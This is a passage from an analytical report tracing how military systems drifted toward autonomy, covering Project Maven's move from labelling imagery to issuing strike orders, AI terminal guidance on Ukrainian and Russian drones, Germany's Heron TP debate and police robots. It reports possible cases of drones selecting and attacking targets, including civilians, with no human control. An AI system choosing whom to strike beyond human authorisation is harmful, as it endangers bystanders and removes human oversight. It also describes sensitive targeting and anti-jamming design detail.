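In 2018 the software reached more than 60 sites, and the team fed it text, photographs, security-camera footage and video from blimps. These new data feeds gave analysts more to look at but didn't change what anyone did with the results.

Two changes in 2020 show why the distinction matters. The team began training its models on satellite photographs, which added another feed. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the Maven Smart System could help with targeting, which gave the output a new purpose. The system could draw the same box around a truck for an analyst counting trucks or an artillery officer planning to destroy one, but the second use moved it from identifying to recommending on the role scale. Kraus does not mention any approval above the corps. It was a good time to review whether an analysts' tool should become a targeting system, because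 no war yet depended on using it that way.

By May 2022 the corps was using Maven to help Ukraine against the Russian invasion, and it sent the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". The Americans chose this name to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia itself, so a search of official papers for the word "target" might miss the practice. Each point often included a possible target's elevation, the time of the sighting and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. After Ukraine received American rocket launchers with GPS-guided missiles, it could strike the points more easily. Maven was arguably now cueing weapons (step 4), although people at both ends still passed the information along and another country fired.

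### Two owners and several contracts

In 2022 the Pentagon split the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That October an official complained that Congress was holding up the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Because NGA was now responsible for the models that detected a truck in an image, and CDAO for much of the software in which officers acted on that detection, an auditor would have needed both organisations' baselines to see what the whole system did.

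The NGA's new director that year had been sharply sceptical of Maven, but Kraus writes that within a few years he was fully convinced of its value. By then the agency used AI so routinely that it had a standard label for intelligence products made with it. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* quotes the director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, saying he wanted AI for everything, "not just targeting". A later investigator can tell from the label that a machine had a part in a product, but not who checked the product or how carefully.

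The contracts are the easiest part of the history to document. In May 2024 the CDAO gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* describes this as the move from prototype to production. In 2025 the Pentagon added up to $795 million, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*, raising the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. These decisions bought more of the same software and extended it to far more people, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026.

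### From sensor to strike order

CSIS and the Pentagon's own public demonstrations make it possible to follow a target through the system as it works now.

1. Drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents arrive on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.
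2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst is responsible for checking the label.
3. A user turns the detection into an entry on a list of targets to work through. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed this in March 2026 with a "left click, right click, left click", as recorded in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).
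4. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user selects one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Sensors film the result, and the user watches it there too.

A person therefore confirms the label, nominates the target, chooses the weapon and gives the order. But as with Israel's Lavender, the software has already determined what that person sees. In Maven, that means which objects have a box around them and which weapon is first on the list.

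Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, but each handover meant another person saw the target. An analyst interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. CSIS says little about the slower duties in the "target" step of the kill chain. It notes that the interface shows information about civilians, but doesn't explain how users check the no-strike list or estimate harm to bystanders.

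The Maven Smart System belongs at step 4 because an officer can now send a strike order through it. An auditor would want to date that change above all others, but can't do so from the public sources. CSIS reports only that features still in development in 2024 are now in wide use. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early work for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system when Manson asked him. The Pentagon, by contrast, usually describes its AI as supporting human decisions.

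### Language models, and users who build their own tools

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Claude then powered the Maven Smart System's language functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can talk with analysts, find patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. Maven had used computer vision to identify objects, and a language model could now help users decide what to do about them. The system was already at the recommending step of the scale, so it stayed there even though its advice became much broader.

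Palantir's language tools also let users build their own assistants and functions without writing code. NATO, which has its own version of the system, built and deployed more than 50 applications in it during 2025. In early 2026 the U.S. Army was developing a course for soldiers who want to build such tools (U.S. Army, 2026). Only a few specialists could modify a Predator, and their office tracked each aircraft. With Maven, a captain at a headquarters may change what the software does, and the change need not appear in any contract or software release.

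After a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found another model, Grok, much faster. He didn't mention whether anyone had compared the models' errors. When tracing a system's history, a new model counts as a software change even if the interface stays the same, because tests of the old model don't carry over to the new one.

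### The memo of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own continuing budget line, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. He moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and the Army was to manage the contracts. An earlier decision had made the NGA's part of Maven a program of record in 2023, but it covered only the analysis of imagery.

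Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and "create clear lines of accountability". These aims are sensible, but they came late. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026) reports that every US combatant command was already using the system. American forces had been striking Iran with its help for more than a week. The Army was still preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, and its lead for Maven training said the system was "being fielded so fast" that lessons had to catch up. The Predator's formal requirement also came after it first fired in combat, but the Air Force then had a handful of armed Predators, while Maven had tens of thousands of users.

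It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Part of the transfer had happened by August, when the CDAO had a new Maven program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury. But a Pentagon official said that month that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On September 22, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) described the change as something Feinberg had ordered, without reporting that it was complete. On October 20, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) described new accounts across the Marine Corps but did not mention the deadline. Feinberg had allowed Michael's office to change the timetable if any task would harm delivery to the forces, so missing the deadline would not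 have broken his instructions.

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who called a system for sharing information and a system for commanding forces "two fundamentally different things". The official said that Maven, as a program of record, could in theory become a system for commanding forces, with targeting done directly from it "rather than just coming up with targets" for humans to review. Feinberg's stated aim was to put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders.

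### NATO and the new doctrine

NATO bought its version in the spring of 2025 and declared it fully operational on June 22, 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system had met the requirements of NATO's operational command and earned security accreditation for classified networks. The head of NATO's Maven team described this as authorisation to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Security accreditation shows that a network protects its secrets, not that the software finds the right targets. In the announcement, a NATO general described only one test, which concerned scripting an exercise and simulating the opposing side.

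Bloomberg reported on June 25 that the Pentagon had also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Russian summary of that report, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), the new text allows for a move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human supervision. At present, a human operator always decides. The drafters cited the speed of future fighting and the progress of America's adversaries. A spokesman for the Joint Staff said the revision came from years of work, and a Pentagon official said that no technology now in use selects and engages targets by itself.

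Unlike with most of the changes in Maven's history, people with authority wrote down where they expected the technology to go. This makes a later move to step 6 easier to defend as a deliberate choice. An official can also no longer object that doctrine assumes a human decision each time. In a system that already carries strike orders, letting the software start the process might take only a modest change to the code.

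### The Iran figures

The best-known figure about Maven is the more than 1,000 Iranian targets it helped the United States strike in the first 24 hours of the war. On March 5, in the first week of the war, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), drawing on Central Command, gave a total of more than 2,000 targets, including 1,000 on the first day. In September, Stanley said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

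These are counts of targets hit. No public figure shows how many of those targets Maven found and how many it only displayed, or how many other targets its users rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how the system had performed.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, the increase since 2003 is about twofold. Tenfold could still be right for a given number of staff, but CSIS doesn't show how it reached the figure.

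One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence, and in March the Pentagon was still examining whether Maven had played any part, according to an introduction to NPR's *Fresh Air* preserved by Stealth Edit Watch. Media reports said the building had once been part of a military complex. If Maven was involved, the fault may have been in an outdated data source, and an algorithm that recognised the building perfectly would not have helped. Even an upgrade that only adds a data feed therefore needs someone to check how old the data is.

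### Speed and judgement

CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Explaining why this might be so, Cukor said that before such software, his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Automating the collection should leave more time for analysis. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper's promise that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

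The strongest published measurement comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is impressive evidence about speed and staffing, although it compares an exercise with a war. It is weak evidence about judgement, which depends on how people use the time they save. The corps used the saving to manage with fewer people, and in Iran at least some of it seems to have gone into striking more targets. Neither use necessarily gives an officer more time to think about each target.

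Manson, however, reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain, according to Newswav's copy of a later article. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her they could rein in the errors "rather well", and that this needed continual testing. CSIS does not describe what record the software keeps of a user's acceptances and refusals, or whether anyone reviews it. Without such a record, it is hard to support or refute a claim that users' judgement has held up.

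People also made terrible mistakes without Maven, such as the US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. The Maven team member who blamed Google's resistance thought that better AI would have saved them. He may be right, but his argument is about more accurate identification, not a faster route from identification to a strike.

### The trace

In the table, "not named" means that the published accounts do not identify who approved the change.

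| Date | What changed | Who approved | Kind of change | Role step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Labelling objects in drone video | Work | New system | 2 |
| 2018 | Text, photographs, security cameras, blimps | Not named | Data feeds | 2 |
| 2018–2020 | Google and a successor leave; Palantir builds the main screen | Google and Apple for the exits; Cukor for the prototypes | Suppliers and interface | 2 |
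| 2020 | 18th Airborne Corps tests targeting | Not named above the corps | New use | 3 |
| 2022 | "Points of interest" for Ukraine | Not named | New use | 3, arguably 4 |
| 2022–2023 | Split between NGA and CDAO | Pentagon leadership, after delay in Congress | Owner | No change |
| May 2024 | $480 million production contract | CDAO | Contract and more users | No change |
| From November 2024 | Claude added | Palantir and Anthropic; official approver not named | New function | No change |
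| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion | Pentagon | Contract only | No change |
| By March 2026 | Strike orders from the same screen | Not named | New connection | 4 |
| March 2026 | Order to create a program of record | Feinberg | Budget and owner | No change |
| June 2026 | NATO version fully operational | NATO's operational command | Accreditation | No change |
| June 2026 | Revised targeting doctrine | Joint Staff | Rule on use | 4, with 6 foreseen |
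| By September 2026 | Claude replaced by ChatGPT and Grok | Pentagon | Supplier and model | No change |

The named approvers mostly signed off on funding, ownership and suppliers. The published record does not name who approved the changes that moved Maven along the role scale after 2017. Secrecy must account for some of these gaps, but on the published record Maven fits the definition of drift better than the Predator does, because Jumper announced that he was turning a reconnaissance aircraft into a weapon. Feinberg did look at Maven as a whole, but by then he was deciding how to fund it and spread it.

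Emelia Probasco, a former Pentagon speechwriter who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded "because it has very little structure". She doubts it would have grown so much as a program of record and worries that becoming one will stifle it. She also thinks Maven is moving into matters that Congress would want to oversee more closely. Both views are plausible but hard to reconcile, because the structure Maven lacked included the reviews where someone could have asked what it was turning into.

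## Tracing changes made by users in wartime: small drones in Ukraine

Unlike Maven, Ukraine's small drones had no office where an investigator could ask who had approved a change. Front-line crews, volunteers and small companies made the changes, and the state usually paid for a change after it had spread.

An investigator therefore has to trace a practice and find out when it became common. The table needs an extra column for whoever made the practice common, such as the volunteers who taught it or the ministry that bought the equipment for it. Evidence can come from purchasing lists, suppliers' plans, wreckage and training courses. Courses are useful because schools tend to teach a function only when enough crews have it. By early 2025, Ukrainian drone schools were adding autonomous navigation to their core courses, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for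 Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

### From camera to weapon

Private Ukrainian companies started making reconnaissance drones after Russia invaded the Donbas in 2014. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, army units also flew consumer camera drones such as the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. A pilot told Lawfare that a soldier without a drone overhead is a "dead man walking".

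Crews then began dropping small munitions from the same kind of aircraft, although DJI opposed military use. Their reason was similar to General Jumper's after Kosovo. They could see a target but often had nothing to hit it with, because Ukraine's artillery was short of shells. This moved the drones directly from step 1 of the role scale to step 5. The same change took six years and a treaty review for the Predator, but a Ukrainian crew could make it as long as their commander didn't object.

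The next change was a drone built for attack. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its camera feed, usually straight into the target. Ukrainian companies made about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs. The same FPV model can serve as an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what it carries, so it is hard to tell its role from its name in an inventory.

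By this stage the state was involved. Brave1, a government body set up in 2023, connects developers with the army and funds their work. Under a separate reward scheme, units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange them for more equipment, so they have a strong reason to want anything that hits more often. The defence ministry also approves designs for service. It approved 140 drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days, which leaves little time to discuss what each design might become. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

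### Software that finishes the approach

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with cheap FPV drones succeeded. Jamming was a major cause of failure, since a drone that loses its radio link near the target usually misses. Hills also blocked signals, video could reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and many pilots were inexperienced.

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, deals with all of these problems. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software then steers the drone to it, with or without a radio link. Ukrainian developers began using AI for this purpose in 2023, according to the military newsletter Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026). One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for roughly $50 to $100, and dozens of manufacturers have built it into their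 drones.

Formal approval came through purchasing. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, and officials started to register guidance modules as separate items that the army could order in bulk. CSIS mentions guidelines for integrating and using the modules. But modules and drone designs are approved separately, and CSIS describes no requirement to review the weapon that results from combining them. Ukraine also had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so a reviewer would have had no standard for deciding whether a combination was one.

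### How much guidance helps

According to the most widely quoted figure, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figure comes from CSIS, which is independent of the manufacturers but did not measure it. People in several military organisations and companies gave Bondar these numbers, and some of them make or sell the product. A proper trial would have the same crews fly both kinds of drone against similar targets. Without one, the possibility that crews save the autonomous drones for easier or more valuable targets can't be ruled out.

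The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says guidance raises the success rate from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. CSIS gives the same 30–50 percent as the success rate of highly skilled pilots. If both sources are right, guidance makes a typical pilot at least three and a half times as successful but an expert perhaps twice as successful. Guidance would then mainly let ordinary soldiers do what only experts could do before. That fits CSIS's finding that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

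CSIS also reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. This is probably the same success-rate estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, because a crew that succeeds 12 percent of the time needs about eight attempts. "Success" here means landing within a "reasonable radius". A drone that lands that close will probably hit a tank but may not destroy it.

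Other evidence from 2025 is less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at a kilometre. Manufacturers told CSIS that one popular system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Better cameras or easier test conditions might explain these differences, but buyers should still expect less than manufacturers claim.

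The 10,000 AI drones of 2024 were about half a percent of that year's drone production. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread to short-range FPVs on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The best outside count for 2026 comes from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. It cites analysts' assessment that intermediate-range drones struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May alone. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of drones Ukraine launched.

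Volunteers first built the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, in their garages, and the Russian state paid for mass production after the drone proved effective at the front. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that every mass-produced version now has basic terminal guidance, and that Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. In both Russia and Ukraine, users tried the function before the state made it standard.

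### From keeping a target to choosing one

With terminal guidance, an FPV drone is still at step 5, because a person chose the target. In US terms it is a semi-autonomous weapon. But the pilot's last chance to call off the attack may now come when they mark the target, since jamming can cut the link at any point after that. If a child then walks up to the target vehicle, the pilot may be unable to stop the attack.

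The simplest guidance software follows a patch of contrast from one video frame to the next. The Molniya's software works this way. It can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it is still far from being able to choose targets sensibly. Ukrainian developers have added recognition, which helps a drone spot vehicles at a distance and see through camouflage. One product, ZIR, automatically detects infantry, cars, trucks and tanks from a kilometre away. Once software has found every possible target in view, the pilot only has to pick one. A developer may need to add little more than a rule for prioritising targets to remove the pilot from that choice.

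Jamming gives developers a reason to write that rule. Some Russian jammers protect a circle of only 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and a pilot can mark the target from outside the circle. But the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. A drone that loses its link that early has no marked target to follow, so it must turn back, crash, fly on without a target or select one itself.

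The most important setting to record in a baseline is what the software does in that situation. This can also vary from flight to flight. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack drone may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission.

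At least one supplier, The Fourth Law, described its full upgrade plan to CSIS in advance. The plan has five stages, in order: terminal guidance, automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that once the first three are combined, a pilot will only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. CSIS considers the plan typical of Ukrainian companies. An official buying the first stage could have asked for the plan and decided then which later stages would need separate permission.

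Jamming did not make this route inevitable. Both armies also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, but a person stays in control until impact. Anyone reviewing a request for protection against jamming should ask whether a cable would be enough.

### Reports of drones that choose for themselves

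In 2025 CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine's forces. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. One interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely.

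Claims about particular Ukrainian drones are harder to assess. In May 2025 Fedorov announced that Brave1 had tested a "mothership" carrying two FPV drones that could find, identify and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the system really was. Trench Art reports that the Hornet, an American-developed drone, "autonomously" hunts supply trucks, but RSIS describes drones of its class as homing in "semi-autonomously". In October 2026 Radio Svoboda ran a headline about drones that find and strike "without an operator", but the soldier it quoted described AI that spots a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it, which could just as well be recognition software helping a pilot.

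The strongest evidence of step 6 concerns Russia's V2U. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile-phone network. Those recovered that October and November had no communication link, but they did have a computer capable of running recognition software. No pilot could have approved a target during the flight, but the missing modem doesn't establish whether the software chose the target or someone set it before launch.

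Bondar also cites a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians and then attacked. Ukraine later recovered the versions with modems, so an operator may still have been in contact with these seven, and the incident does not establish that the drones chose their own targets.

The most specific allegation comes from a more recent opinion article in The Moscow Times, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026). It asserts that on July 6, 2026, a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A month later, the experts Al-Monitor consulted still knew of no confirmed case. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can also select targets.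 It links to research by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, which cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim about selecting targets, so the two reports should count as one source.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia has flown armed drones that nobody could control after launch. The claim that one of them picked a particular victim is still unconfirmed. Confirming it would require the software or mission data from the drone that struck, or the orders its crew received.

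| Change | When it became common | Pressure | Who made it normal | Formal approval | Role step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | 2014 to 2022 | Soldiers had too little warning of attacks | Private makers, volunteers, army units | None published for consumer models | 1 |
| Munitions on the same aircraft | From 2022 | Shortage of shells | Crews and their commanders | None published | 5 |
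| FPV attack drones | 2023 to 2024 | Shortage of shells | Volunteers, Brave1, state purchasing and rewards | Design by design | 5 |
| Terminal guidance | 2025 to 2026 | Jamming, inexperienced pilots | Developers, drone schools, state purchasing | As a component | 5 |
| Choosing among targets | Reported from 2025, not confirmed | Jamming, loss of pilots | Developers, Brave1 trials | None published | 6 |

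This history fits the definition of drift, although almost everyone involved knew the direction. Officials and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that their goal was to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines, but nobody had put that goal into a written strategy that someone else could approve, amend or refuse. President Zelenskyy has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

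### The Ukrainian case

Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, as the UN Charter allows, and Russia has many more soldiers. Russian units, notably Rubicon, also hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. More autonomy would let pilots launch from farther away and allow one pilot to direct several attacks. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and Russia is developing them. The title of an article in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, conveys some of the impatience with outside criticism.

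This case is strong for terminal guidance, where a person has chosen the target. A drone that stays on a tank may well be safer for bystanders than one that loses its signal and comes down at random. The case is weaker for drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine has the right to defend itself, but each attack must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot. Mistaking a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier for the enemy is a more serious error than missing a tank, and none of the published hit rates measure how often it happens. Ukrainian troops also have reason to want this measured, because they work underneath these drones.

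## Finding the decisions that mattered

The Predator, Maven and Ukraine's small drones all eventually took part in attacks. Someone who studies only such histories may mistake their shared features, such as a war, a cheap modification or rushed office staff, for causes. Systems that never carried a weapon may have had the same features. Because of this selection bias, an investigator who picks cases by their outcome can't tell from them what produces that outcome.

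The Predator's wings, for example, had attachment points from the start, which helped the Air Force to arm it. But a military with an aircraft able to carry missiles does not always fit them soon. Germany leased five such aircraft in 2018 and spent years deciding not to arm them.

Delays and reversals are especially useful for comparison because the equipment stays the same. If a parliament turns down a missile in 2020 and accepts it for the same aircraft in 2022, the investigator can look for what changed other than the hardware. Outright refusals are harder to find, since they leave no aircraft to examine and often no file. Investigators can look for them in budget lines dropped during negotiations, clauses struck from drafts, and equipment in storage. The refusals that become public are probably not typical, because most engineers and officers who refuse do so quietly.

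### Germany and the Heron TP

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, began flying an unarmed Israeli drone, the Heron 1, in Afghanistan in 2010, and wanted a larger successor, the Heron TP. According to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022), a critical history of the affair, the argument about arming the Heron TP began with a parliamentary hearing in 2014. In March 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (SPD) agreed that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, would decide on weapons only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. Germany's lease of the Heron TP followed in June. It restricted Germany to unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*.

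All the leased aircraft could nevertheless carry weapons, as the German government told parliament in December 2022 (Bundesregierung, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*). The defence ministry had even chosen a missile in 2018. Separating the aircraft from its missile let the SPD support a drone without supporting a combat drone, and it left parliament a real decision to make later. The Predator's baseline had not recorded what the aircraft could carry or who had to agree before it did.

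The leased equipment also included a laser for marking targets for jets or artillery. Adding such a laser had moved the Predator from observing to guiding weapons. The German debate was about missiles, and the laser seems to have attracted little attention.

The defence ministry (BMVg) made its case for arming drones in its July 2020 report, *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte*. Its best example came from Kunduz in Afghanistan. On August 31, 2019, a Heron 1 watched the Taliban set up a rocket launcher and fire eight rockets at the German camp, four of which landed inside. The drone's warning meant that nobody was hurt, but an armed drone could have destroyed the launcher. Pilots described being "condemned to watch" while comrades came under attack. The ministry also argued that a drone can observe for hours before anyone fires, and that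 a small warhead endangers fewer bystanders than a fighter jet's bombs.

Critics replied that armed drones shift risk from soldiers to bystanders, and that pilots in no danger might fire more readily. They also pointed out that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014. The ministry answered that its pilots would work from inside the area of operations and that officers at several levels would check each strike. The law did not settle the matter. The Max Planck Institute's *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme* advised parliament that neither international nor constitutional law generally forbids armed drones.

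Dahlmann (2020) made a more unusual argument in *Heron TP*, a paper for the Berlin think tank SWP. She thought arming five drones was fairly harmless in itself and not very useful, since five could not protect all the Bundeswehr's camps and convoys. She worried that engineers would then move one function after another from the ground station to the aircraft, each time for speed or resistance to jamming, and that human control would shrink as they did. She urged the Bundestag to use the decision on the Heron TP to set a clear limit on autonomy.

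By December 2020 the ministry had the purchase contract ready, according to the broadcaster DW. The SPD had signalled that it would agree, but then refused. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. Rolf Mützenich, who led the party in parliament, said there had been too little public debate. Internationale Politik Quarterly objected that Germans had been debating the subject since 2013. The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, announced his resignation from that post. Olaf Scholz, the SPD finance minister, did not forward the ministry's application to the committees that had to approve it. The Greens went further. *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen*, a motion by Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter (2020), proposed that Germany should neither buy nor use armed drones.

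Sixteen months later, on April 6, 2022, the Bundestag's budget committee approved 140 missiles for about €152 million. Scholz was now chancellor and governed with the Greens and the liberal FDP. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) linked the decision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February. But Overt Defense (2022) notes that the coalition, which took office in December 2021, had already written the arming of drones into its founding agreement. So the invasion may have made the final vote easier, but it can't explain why the parties changed their position. A bargain with the FDP, which had long favoured armed drones, is a more likely reason.

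The approval required parliament to explicitly allow combat use for each mission, crews to work from the area of operations, and the government to write binding principles for two committees to approve. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) adds that 60 of the missiles were for training. The sceptics gained less from these conditions than it seems, because the constitution already required the Bundestag's consent before any armed deployment abroad, and Dahlmann had observed in 2020 that most of the ministry's draft principles already applied to its unarmed drones.

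The conditions also covered only German missions. In October 2023 Germany reportedly allowed Israel to use two of the leased drones against Hamas, according to Shephard Media's *Germany green-lights Israel's use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas*. The German government had expected its own first armed Heron TPs in mid-2024, but the military situation in Israel delayed them, according to Wall's *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP*.

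Some of what Dahlmann predicted has happened. In May 2022 the budget committee decided that the Heron TP's European successor should also carry weapons. In February 2026 it approved €540 million for a first order of attack drones that destroy themselves on impact (dpa, *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones*, 2026). The government says it rejects fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons entirely beyond human control, and it wants future weapons to have "autonomous functions". This policy still allows the gradual change she described. However, the war in Ukraine changed German defence policy so much that Germany might have bought these drones even if the Heron TP had stayed unarmed.

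### Dallas and San Francisco

On July 7, 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and barricaded himself in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive. He was the first person US police are known to have killed with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, said every other option would have put his officers in grave danger.

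In a single night, a robot built to keep people away from bombs became a way to deliver one. This was not drift under the definition used here, because Brown knew what he was approving. He was deciding about one gunman, but his decision became a precedent for any department that owned a similar robot.

The same question came up in San Francisco because of a California law, Assembly Bill 481. The law required police forces to list their military equipment and its uses, and required their elected governing bodies to approve a policy for it in public. The local news site Mission Local reported that the department's first draft did not mention whether robots could use force. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding it. The police crossed this out and added a clause allowing robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as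 good. Someone who read only the approved policy would miss this exchange, when people first had to decide whether robots could use force.

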